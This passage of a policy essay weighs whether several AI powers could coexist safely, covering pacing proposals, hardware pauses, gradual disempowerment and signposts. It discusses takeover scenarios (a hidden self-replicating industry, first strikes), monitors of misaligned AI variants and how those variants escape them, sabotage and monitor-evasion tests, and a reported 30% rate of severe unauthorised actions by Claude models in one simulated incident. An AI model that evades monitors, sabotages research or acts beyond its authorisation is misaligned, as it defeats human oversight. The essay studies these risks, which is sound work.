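Amodei believes competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few of these messages, those companies became much more interested in the practice. He admits that this "Race to the Top" works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. It should also work best among companies that compete for the same staff, so a newcomer in another country, hiring people who never considered Anthropic, would face little of this pressure.

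### Obedient AI and seizures of power

Solving alignment for every operator could make one of the other conditions harder to meet. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders, partly because this seems easier than giving an AI good values, and partly because people who run AI projects like power. In a fairly slow takeoff, AGI would spread because the first owner couldn't easily stop others from building their own. The owner would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then monitor everyone, which might fail or lead to nuclear war.

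Each owner could then tell its AI to hide, build factories that copy themselves, improve itself and attack once it was strong enough. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which the first to attack probably wins and owners who hope for peace lose.

Having more owners makes an attempt to seize power much more likely. If each owner has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of trying each year, the annual chance of at least one attempt is 2.5 per cent with five owners and 39 per cent with a hundred. Herd thinks a handful of governments could coexist for a while but not indefinitely, and notes that only nine states have had to manage the nuclear standoff. On the same assumption, even five owners would have a 22 per cent chance of at least one attempt within ten years.

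Herd's claim that the first attacker probably wins is the least certain step in his argument. Suppose a hidden industry starts at a thousandth of its rivals' combined size and doubles every month. It overtakes them after ten months if they don't grow, but never does if they double every month too. The rivals could also try to detect it by the energy and materials it uses. Herd quotes Eli Tyre, who makes the assumptions clearer. Tyre thinks a pre-emptive strike becomes necessary if the decisive kind of conflict favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and if somebody can prepare for it cheaply or secretly. These conditions mostly concern the offence-defence balance. If defence is strong and secret preparation is hard, obedient AI can spread without giving the first attacker a victory.

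Obedient AI is also a danger inside a country. A leader who wants to seize power illegally has so far needed soldiers and officials, who may refuse, but an AI aligned only to its operator would obey. One remedy is to build AI that refuses such orders, but then someone has to decide which orders are illegitimate, and anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to obey.

Herd himself ends up hoping for a central solution. He wants the first owners of superhuman AGI to declare a global moratorium, enforce it with their AIs and share the benefits widely. They would later hand control to a sovereign AI, once they had got its values right.

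### Proposals to pace the frontier

Slower progress would give defenders more warning and developers more time to work on alignment. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of progress, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

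Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. Unlike a pause, pacing would control the speed of progress rather than stop it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody has worked out what this would mean in practice, and fears that governments will adopt a flawed version in a crisis.

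Amodei's November 2026 plan relies on American law. It would require risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators inside the laboratories. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he also suggested letting the government block training or releases, and making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait.

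The wait would have the most effect if takeoff became very fast. If each new model helps build its successor, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 14-day wait 26, however quickly the AI works. But none of these waits limits how much each generation improves on the last, and older models could continue doing research during the wait.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a limit on capability instead. Under their plan, developers would agree how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Such a limit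 would favor a balance of power, because rivals could catch up while the leader waited below it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also lists preventing a concentration of power as one benefit of competition.

An American slowdown can't last long if China doesn't join it. If China were four months behind and kept its current speed while American companies went half as fast, it would catch up in eight months. Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would slow China too, because its companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. If that reduced China's speed by a quarter, it would catch up in 16 months, still far short of the many years Lifland wants.

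The AI Futures Project therefore proposes Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains it in *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and track down existing ones. They would move the chips to data centres that each side could audit, and both would raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate. Everyone in the world could use the resulting AI. In the mid-2030s the two countries would stop raising the ceiling at the level of the most brilliant humans and spend about ten years using AI at that level to solve alignment.

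Plan A would reduce rival lag almost to nothing and give defenders years of warning, but it would do so by putting two governments in charge of nearly all advanced computing. Alexander describes the other countries as observers who don't really vote. They would be safe only as long as the two governments kept their agreement and treated them well. The planners don't expect the arrangement to last forever. They estimate that audits would miss about 1.5 per cent of chips, enough to give a cheating government a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. Alexander also notes that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years.

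### The charge of regulatory capture

Pacing could also concentrate power among companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, but the makers of many small custom models can't. A $10 million audit would cost 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 10 per cent for one with $100 million.

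Some supporters of regulation share the worry. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) rejects the idea that AI needs no rules but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them.

Their commercial interest doesn't make the proposals wrong, and both companies say they have accepted costly delays themselves. Exempting small developers would answer much of Sacks's objection, but it is hard to decide who counts as small. Buterin recalls that a Californian bill covered models costing over $100 million to train, and that DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million soon afterward. A threshold low enough to cover dangerous models that anyone can download would also burden the new rivals that a distributed exit needs.

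Buterin also objects to ordinary regulation because he thinks militaries are the most likely to build a catastrophic superintelligence, and that governments usually exempt their own militaries and close contractors from safety rules. Such rules could slow private companies while leaving the state free to get ahead.

### A hardware pause that treats everyone alike

Buterin's proposed emergency pause is designed to avoid this favouritism. Hardware would need weekly permission from three international bodies to keep running, and at least one of the bodies would have no military connections. Each permission would cover all the hardware at once, so the bodies couldn't let one army or company continue while they stopped everyone else. Random inspections would check that manufacturers had built the restriction into their hardware.

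The scheme would exempt consumer devices, since it aims to cut most, not all, of the world's computing power. Buterin also expects the inconvenience of getting a signature online every week to discourage governments from extending the scheme to those devices.

The bodies would still have considerable power, because any one of them could stop the world's industrial AI by refusing to sign. Suppose each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing in a given year. If the hardware needs all three signatures, the chance of a wrongful shutdown that year is about 14 per cent. If it needs only two, the chance falls below 1 per cent, but two careless bodies could then keep the hardware running even if the third saw a real danger.

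Of the proposals here, this one fits a distributed exit best, because it gives nobody an advantage. It has to start early, because chips sold beforehand would keep running. The few countries that make advanced chips would also have to agree to it. Buterin also proposes making equipment owners legally liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would encourage many people to improve their security without a central body directing them.

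### The chance that all four conditions hold

Suppose each of the four conditions has a 60 per cent chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent. If they always hold or fail together, it is 60 per cent. If they conflict, it can be as low as zero, because the four 40 per cent chances of failure add up to 160 per cent, and 100 per cent is enough for at least one condition to fail in every possible future.

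Where the true figure lies depends on how the conditions affect one another:

| Pair | Effect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff and fast diffusion | Mostly help each other | The same lag leaves rivals less far behind in capability |
| Slow takeoff and cheap alignment | Help each other | A month of alignment work costs less capability |
| Slow takeoff and strong defence | Help each other | Defenders get more warning |
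| Fast diffusion and cheap alignment | Mostly hinder each other | Leaders have less time to spend, and less careful developers join |
| Fast diffusion and strong defence | Mixed | Defenders and attackers get the same tools |
| Cheap alignment and strong defence | Mixed | People can trust AI to build defences, but attackers' AI obeys them too |

These effects can offset one another. Suppose takeoff has a 60 per cent chance of being slow, and alignment and defence each have an 80 per cent chance of holding if it is slow and a 30 per cent chance if it is fast, but are otherwise independent. Alignment and defence then each have a 60 per cent chance of holding overall. The chance that takeoff is slow and both hold is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 38 per cent, compared with 22 per cent if all three were independent.

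Suppose capabilities spread quickly in only 40 per cent of those favourable futures, perhaps because the agreement that slowed takeoff also restricted who could build AI. The chance that all four conditions hold falls to 15 per cent, close to what it would be if the conditions were independent. If the agreement let more rivals build AI and capabilities spread quickly in 80 per cent of those futures, the chance would be 31 per cent. The terms of an agreement to slow AI can therefore affect the chance as much as whether governments slow it at all.

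## Whether the conditions are enough

Even if all four conditions hold, people might survive every attack and still lose out, because competition between AI-run companies and states could leave them with less and less. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz uses the term "Phase 2" for the problem that comes after we have solved alignment and prevented catastrophic misuse.

### Competition among AI-run actors

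Raymond Arnold's 2025 essay *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* starts from optimistic assumptions. Superintelligent systems are somewhat kind, defensive systems stop any AI that tries to improve itself explosively, and an early agreement reserves Earth for humans. Arnold still guesses that most ordinary humans would die, or die out, 10 to 80 years later, and thinks 80 very unrealistic. The argument runs as follows:

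1. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify.
2. At least one lineage of minds will try to take as many resources as it can, and its descendants will do the same.
3. The solar system eventually runs out of unclaimed resources. Until then, everyone can grow without taking anything from anybody else.
4. No authority or coalition dominates the rest.
5. Evolution therefore favours whoever spends least on anything except expansion, and it works hundreds or thousands of times faster than people expect.

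A multipolar outcome by definition has no dominant authority, so supporters of a distributed exit have to dispute a different part of the argument.

A small advantage in growth can be decisive. Suppose generous actors, who give people a tenth of what they could reinvest, start with 99 per cent of all resources, and selfish actors have the rest. If selfish actors' resources double every year and generous actors' grow at nine-tenths of that rate, the selfish actors will own half of everything after about 66 years. If the doubling time is a month, it will take five and a half years. But the advantage has to last, and Arnold concedes that some human groups deliberately have many children and have not come to dominate.

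Arnold assumes that nobody fully solves alignment, but the problem would remain even if AI obeyed its operators. One commenter on the essay pointed out that the AI's owners would also compete, and that such competition tends to favour the most vicious.

Defence is a more promising basis for challenging Arnold's argument. Another commenter noted that if people could hold one region of space against any attacker, they would lose the rest of the universe but not their lives. The commenter doubted this was possible, and Arnold doubts that any defence can hold against someone who already owns the resources of whole galaxies. The defence condition has so far concerned rivals of similar strength, but to defeat Arnold's argument it would have to hold against opponents that had become vastly richer.

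Arnold accepts that superintelligent systems could agree to stop this kind of evolution. They would have to agree while the systems that still cared about anything else were strong enough to enforce the agreement, and a one-year delay might be too long.

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) calculates how much enforcement would keep misaligned AI variants from spreading. In the model, AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave people a share *x*, and misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability *q* and remove a fraction σ of its resources, misaligned variants spread only if σ*q* < *x*. When *x* is 0.1 and σ is 0.5, catching more than one in five misaligned variants is enough to stop the spread.

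Monitors drawn from the AI population they oversee get worse as misaligned variants spread among them. If they initially catch 80 per cent of misaligned variants, aligned variants recover as long as misaligned ones make up less than three-quarters of the population. If they initially catch 25 per cent, that limit falls to a fifth. Imperfect enforcement can therefore work, but only if the monitors can reach every variant. A lineage that left the solar system early might escape them.

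### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control without any AI seeking power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed human work and cooperation. About 60 per cent of America's GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages, and with them much of their influence as customers.

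Revenue from AI could make governments less responsive to their citizens, as oil revenue tends to do, because rulers would depend less on taxes. AI could also remove a check on ideologies that ruin their followers. These used to fade when their followers' communities failed, but AI systems could keep spreading them however much they harmed people.

Using one institution to repair another can make matters worse. If the state replaces lost wages with payments, citizens come to depend on it just as it stops needing them. Competition also discourages restraint, because a company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that does not, and countries face the same pressure. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts an earlier stage in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their output reflects human values less well, important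 work could drift away from what people want before AI replaces anyone entirely.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people get richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

Mohseni's bargaining model shows when dependence protects people. Let *h* be the share of resources people need to be as well off as they were before AI. Let *d* be the fraction of its output that AI would lose without their cooperation, and *c* the fraction they could make it lose if bargaining failed. An AI that cares nothing for people will agree to leave them that well off only if

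*h* < *d* + *c*.

People will not get what they need if they need 10 per cent, but AI would lose only 5 per cent without them and they could impose a loss of only 2 per cent. Economic growth can make *h* very small, but once *d* and *c* reach zero, people will not get even that small share. Mohseni assumes that both fall as AI improves, but does not prove it. If AI systems have no goals of their own, the bargain is between the people who control them and everybody else.

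### What owners, voters and AI advisers could do

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson finds the economic argument unconvincing. He argues that people will still own capital when wages disappear, that AI can invest it for them, and that governments can tax AI earnings at more than 50 per cent. If alignment works, he adds, truthful AI advisers will also warn leaders that they are about to lose control, and there will be few enough leaders for them to strike a deal. He expects power to end up with a small elite rather than nobody. He guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

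There is less hope of a deal in a distributed exit, because fast diffusion increases the number of parties. In his best case for the opposing view, Davidson imagines about 20 frontier companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of firms adapting models. In this scenario, customers prefer AIs that flatter them, so few hear the warnings. No country lets a rival's AI inspect its systems, so no AI can verify another's promises. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, but he still thinks such large changes are unlikely.

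In the comments, Kulveit replied that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it, and that people can keep formal control without real power. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say over how it is spent. Another commenter objected that kings lost their power through revolutions and executions, not through a process nobody noticed. That is a good reason to expect a visible struggle, although many of the kings who expected one still lost.

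Voters could resist as well. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes human-owned companies for AI agents, relies on people's continuing power to vote and regulate. A critic commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment* asked what would stop politicians from winning elections by opposing an economy that starved people to serve AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that the theory includes only feedback that worsens the problem and leaves out protest, organised opposition and social conflict, which have redirected earlier technologies.

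Jedlička is right that a society is unlikely to slide into disaster without a fight. But opposition will work best while governments still need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI surveillance and automated security forces could later stop unrest before it puts pressure on anyone.

Giving every person a loyal AI adviser would only partly help. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit argues that companies and governments would buy more powerful advisers and coordinate them better. Today an individual can sometimes outsmart a large company because the company also relies on human brains. Kulveit concludes that people need a state committed to empowering its citizens. One commenter suggested that such a state could give everyone an equally powerful AI representative and have the representatives debate under fixed rules,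 as in a parliament. A country could try this without waiting for other countries.

### War between powers that cannot defeat each other

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the main danger of a multipolar outcome is "long-term ineffectual warfare", in which humans die as bystanders. Meeting their timing condition does not prevent this, because in their model both a failed attack and a successful defence leave the two powers as long-term enemies.

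Humanity would face the risk from a single winner once, whereas rival powers could go to war in any year. Suppose humanity would have a 10 per cent chance of surviving under a single winner, and several powers would be safe apart from a 2 per cent annual chance of a war that kills everyone. The chance of survival under several powers would stay above 10 per cent for about 114 years. If alignment were easy enough that a single winner offered a 90 per cent chance, several powers would be the safer option for only five years. The risk of war therefore matters more in this comparison if alignment succeeds, although people who survived under a single winner might live under a dictator.

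A slow takeoff should help keep the peace. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that peace between great powers may depend on avoiding abrupt shifts in power and the commitment problems they produce. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that leaders and their aims change, so even a sincere promise may not last. It therefore considers "foreclosure guarantees", actions that make it difficult or impossible for a state to destroy its rivals later. A leading state that helped its rivals build strong defences would be giving such a guarantee.

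AI might make commitments more binding, but people can use binding commitments for threats and extortion as well as for peace. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns of a "commitment race", in which each side hurries to commit first. Some of these commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives each side a reason to hand more decisions to AI.

### Further conditions and who could meet them

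These arguments imply that people also need lasting bargaining power. Each country could protect some of it independently. Davidson suggests giving everyone money from AI taxes but requiring them to invest it and spend only the returns, so that their income doesn't depend on a new government decision every year. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and electricity that AI needs still depends on humans, and preserving people's ability to impose costs on AI.

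Competition between suppliers can destroy this leverage. If AI can buy the same chips from several groups, it can make them compete until each gets no more than it would without a deal. Suppliers that acted together would keep their leverage, but everyone else would then depend on how those suppliers treated them. Countries that protect their citizens' role at a high economic cost also risk falling behind those that do not.

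Rival powers need ways to make and enforce agreements too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development and monitor each other without any higher authority. In the paper's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader, which gives the leader time to notice and respond. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the leader has less and less time to do this. After 18.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months.

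Closer rivals find it harder to agree. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Between equally capable countries, an agreement works only if a cheater would need a lead of about seven months to win. Strong defences could make attacks harder and also raise the lead a cheater needs, which may make agreements possible. Gan's figures are illustrative and cover only two countries, whereas ten powers would have 45 pairs of rivals to monitor.

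Better technology might make monitoring fast enough. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that with nearly immediate verification, a cheater might have only hours in which to win. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is much more pessimistic, arguing that a state can't stop military AI without crippling its economy. This is a strong objection to banning AI, but a weaker one to a shared limit on new models that leaves existing ones in use.

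The hardest condition to meet without a central authority is a lasting limit on competition. Arnold has seen no vision of a good long-term future without some "pretty godlike" process to stop the most aggressive expansion. Mohseni's result suggests that partial enforcement could be enough. Several powers could share enforcement, each punishing any actor that took too much. No member would have to control the others, so this could still count as a distributed exit. But the coalition would have to stay stronger than everyone outside it, watch them all and survive its own disputes. If humans lost all leverage over the AI systems doing the enforcing, human safety would depend on whether those systems were aligned.

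People may therefore have to agree on these arrangements early. Davidson would leave most work on gradual disempowerment until the problem is clearer and stronger AI can help. Waiting makes sense for choosing taxes or designing elections, which governments can change later. It is riskier for commitments that must bind powerful AI systems or their owners. Mohseni points out that they will be stronger later, and a bargain made then will reflect that.

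## Signposts that the distributed path is opening or closing

A signpost is an observation that should shift belief about whether the distributed path is becoming more or less viable. A good signpost is much more likely to appear if the path is opening than if it is closing, or the reverse. Outsiders can see it, and developers can't easily fake it. It also has to appear early, because waiting for clearer evidence is safe only if the evidence arrives while people can still act on it.

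### How far one observation should shift belief

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an observer gives the distributed path a 20 per cent chance of staying open until 2030. The signpost is whether three developers stay within three months of one another on private tests throughout 2027. The observer thinks this has a 60 per cent chance of happening if the path stays open and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 3, and Bayes' rule says how to use it:

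new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4. If the developers stay close, the odds rise to 3 to 4, or a 43 per cent chance. If they don't, the odds are multiplied by 40/80, or a half, and fall to 1 to 8, or an 11 per cent chance.

Gaming weakens a signpost by making a favourable result common whether the path is opening or closing. If companies could tune their models to the tests, close scores might appear half the time even when the path was closing. The ratio would then be only 1.2, and close scores would raise the chance to just 23 per cent, rather than the original 43 per cent. A second, independent signpost with a ratio of 3 would raise that 43 per cent to 69 per cent, but one that repeated the same test results would add nothing.

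Waiting for a signpost to become reliable can delay the response to it. *METR Time Horizons* recounts that METR's original report suggested progress might have sped up in 2024, but had only six data points. A later update confirmed that time horizons were doubling about every three and a half months. At that rate, they more than triple during a six-month wait for more data.

### Published indicators and forecasts

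In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments track AI's reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the automation of AI research, economic effects, spending on computing power, and abilities that affect national security. They warn against tying automatic responses to these indicators, because AI has already passed many once-remarkable thresholds without much change in policy. But they want governments to decide in advance what would make them reassess their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself or automating more than half of AI research.

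Both could happen soon. At METR's current doubling time, the best time horizon would grow from 27 hours to 80, or two working weeks, in under six months. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). If that share kept rising by five percentage points a month, it would pass half in January 2027. However, the figure comes from one company, which decides for itself what counts as high-level supervision.

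*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and whether people can still oversee it. Companies could easily report some of them, such as how many researchers they employ, how they divide their computing power and what their AI may do without approval. Others need experiments, such as telling an AI to sabotage research and counting how often the company's monitoring catches it. The measures work best together. For example, a company might employ fewer researchers because AI has replaced them or because money is short, and its spending on chips would help show which.

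The paper suggests that governments could collect sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. But totals would hide the differences between companies, which matter most for a distributed exit. Across five companies of equal size, the average share of research done by AI is 20 per cent whether AI does 20 per cent at each company or 80 per cent at one and 5 per cent at each of the others. In the second case, the leading company may be about to pull far ahead of its rivals.

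80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks* reports that Ajeya Cotra prefers public disclosure for a different reason. The useful indicators keep changing, and she doubts that a small agency could interpret them quickly or raise a credible alarm. Current reporting rules don't reliably provide either kind of disclosure. Chan and colleagues' September paper finds that these rules either don't properly cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify which indicators to report.

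Even good data wouldn't show when to act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that such measures don't come with a threshold for unacceptable risk. Some, such as the number of defects that human reviewers missed, also lag behind events.

Forecasts might help set thresholds, but the best-known ones predict when AI will reach human level rather than how many actors will control it. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. Prediction markets and models based on computing power gave dates in the 2030s, and some heads of AI companies predicted human-level AI within one to four years. The survey predates reasoning models, so its date deserves little weight now.

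A more relevant figure is *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Chan and colleagues' September paper cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If *r* stayed that high after AI had automated all the research, and nothing else held progress back, AI would improve ten times as fast within about 18 months. A rival four months behind would then trail by as much as 40 months of progress at today's pace. The estimates are very uncertain, and a shortage of chips for experiments could prevent this speedup.

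AI forecasters also have a weak record. Convergence Analysis notes that predictions in a 2019 tournament on AI progress only narrowly beat chance. In a later tournament on existential risk, experts and skilled forecasters still disagreed after months of debate. Convergence Analysis suggests comparing strategies across several scenarios, then forecasting whatever would change the choice between them. A city deciding whether to install air filters, for example, could use a forecast of when open models will help novices in a laboratory, but not of which company will lead in 2028.

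### OpenAI's perplexity yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure of AI capability that all developers could share. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI techniques draw on intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a huge body of data, so better prediction should indicate greater capability.

If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the piece of text that actually comes next at position *i*, its loss over *N* pieces is

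loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct continuation a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Lower is better. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI.

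Perplexity has real advantages as a signpost. A developer can measure it before a model is ready for release, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But it leaves out later training, as Kaplan noted in December when he published Anthropic's own loss curve. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures he used for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

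| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

Anyone who tracked AI progress by perplexity alone would have misjudged it twice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though reasoning models arrived in that time. Then OpenAI's loss fell sharply in 2026 without a matching break in the trend of the capability indices.

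A limit on perplexity would probably slow progress but not stop it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, analysed 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. If closed models behaved the same way, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Closed models might behave differently, because companies would put more effort into the later stages of training once a limit applied to the first.

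Companies could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, though perhaps not a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. If one company then broke the agreement, it could advance very quickly, and a distributed exit most needs to avoid such a jump. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit as a first standard that developers could improve.

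Kaplan prefers to combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. The combination is a better basis for a signpost because progress hidden on one measure should still show up in the others.

Broad capability scores can disagree as well. On the one measure where Epoch AI found no acceleration, models get only five attempts at each programming task and no outside tools. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suspects that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, so he would watch Anthropic's most closely for signs that AI is speeding up its own development. An index dominated by programming would be a poor guide to progress in defence against pandemics.

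### Signposts for the four conditions

The thresholds below are judgements. A reading between the opening and closing columns should change the assessment little, and a reading that lasts six months should count for more than a single one.

| Condition | What to measure | Who publishes it, or could | Opening | Closing | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | Doubling time of AI time horizons | METR | Over 6 months | Under 2 months | Real research may advance more slowly than test tasks |
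| Slow takeoff | Share of AI research that AI does with little supervision | Anthropic and OpenAI | Under 50% through 2027 | Over 50%, with progress speeding up | Companies define and count their own successes |
| Fast diffusion | Rival lag on private tests | Epoch AI, in part | At least three developers within 3 months | One developer over 6 months ahead | Unreleased models are missing |
| Fast diffusion | Time from a model's first internal use to its release | Developers, with auditors | Under 1 month | Over 4 months | The public version may be weaker |
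| Fast diffusion | Largest developer's share of computing power for frontier AI | Outside analysts | Under 30% | Over 50% | Better algorithms can replace chips |
| Cheap alignment | Severe unauthorised actions in independent tests | UK AISI | Under 1% for two generations, at several developers | No improvement over two generations | Models may recognise the test |
| Cheap alignment | Smaller developers' success in reproducing leaders' alignment results | Government testers | Two succeed within 6 months | None succeeds within a year | A method may fail on stronger models |
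| Strong defence | Time from a flaw's discovery to its installed fix in hospitals and utilities | Security agencies | 95% installed within 3 months | Under half installed after 6 months | An available patch may not be an installed one |
| Strong defence | Share of public rooms with air cleaning that has worked in trials | Governments | Over half | Under 5% when AI gives novices real help in laboratories | Owners may switch off noisy equipment |
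| Strong defence | DNA suppliers' response to disguised test orders | Regulators | Every major supplier refuses dangerous orders | Any major supplier fills one | Small foreign suppliers may escape the tests |

**Takeoff.** The length of tasks that AI systems can do now doubles about every 3.6 months. If the doubling time fell to two months, a rival four months behind would face systems that could do tasks four times as long as its own could. Task length would grow about 4,000-fold in the two years a city might need to install air filters. The 50 per cent threshold for research comes from Sarma and colleagues, but crossing it should count as a sign that the path is closing only if progress also speeds up, because the work left to people can limit the overall pace.

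**Diffusion.** The thresholds follow Kokotajlo's judgement that a three-month lead would reassure him and a six-month lead would probably be too long. A developer that holds a model back for more than four months could be more than three months ahead even if its public models are tied with its rivals'. A developer with over half of the computing power would have more than all its rivals combined, though outsiders can badly misjudge how much a company uses. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far fewer than outsiders had estimated.

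The lag between restricted and public models doesn't show by itself whether the distributed path is opening or closing, so observers should compare it with the time defenders need. Open-weight models took about six months to match the hacking ability of the first restricted Mythos model, so installing fixes within three months would leave a reasonable margin. Maintainers of open-source software are still far from that pace.

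**Alignment.** Testers need about 300 runs without a severe unauthorised action to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. A rate of 1 per cent would be far lower than the 30 per cent that newer Claude models showed in one simulated incident, but it would still be unsafe, because a million similar runs would produce about 10,000 such actions. It also matters whether smaller developers can reproduce the alignment method, because a method known only to the leading developers doesn't make alignment affordable for everyone else.

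**Biology.** The threshold for air cleaning comes from Buterin's optimistic figures, under which his three defences would each need to cover slightly more than half of contacts to stop a disease with an R₀ of 3. If trials show weaker effects than he assumes, the threshold would rise. For DNA orders, the supplier with the weakest screening matters more than the average supplier.

### Political signposts

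Governments can change some of these signposts overnight. The June 2026 export directive cut off customers' access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. A second withdrawal that lasted more than two months, or excluded allied governments indefinitely, would be a strong sign that the distributed path is closing. Published criteria and guaranteed notice for withdrawals would be a sign that it is opening, especially if a government kept to them in its next crisis.

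An American ban on open-weight models would also be a sign that the distributed path is closing, though a Chinese decision to stop publishing them could do more to lengthen public lag. A delay of a few months should not count as a sign of closing if the government names the defences it wants installed and sets an end date.

The merger or nationalisation of leading laboratories is probably the most informative political signpost, because one decision can remove several independent rivals. It is reasonable to treat the path as closing when fewer than three independent powers are within six months of the frontier, since with three, two can still combine against the strongest. Companies with different names can be under the same control, so observers should ask who can order a laboratory's training runs, dismiss its managers or cut off its customers.

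Spending on installed equipment is better evidence of resilience than announced budgets are. If a good trial showed that air filters prevented infections in care homes and the government still didn't buy them, uncertainty about the science could no longer explain the delay.

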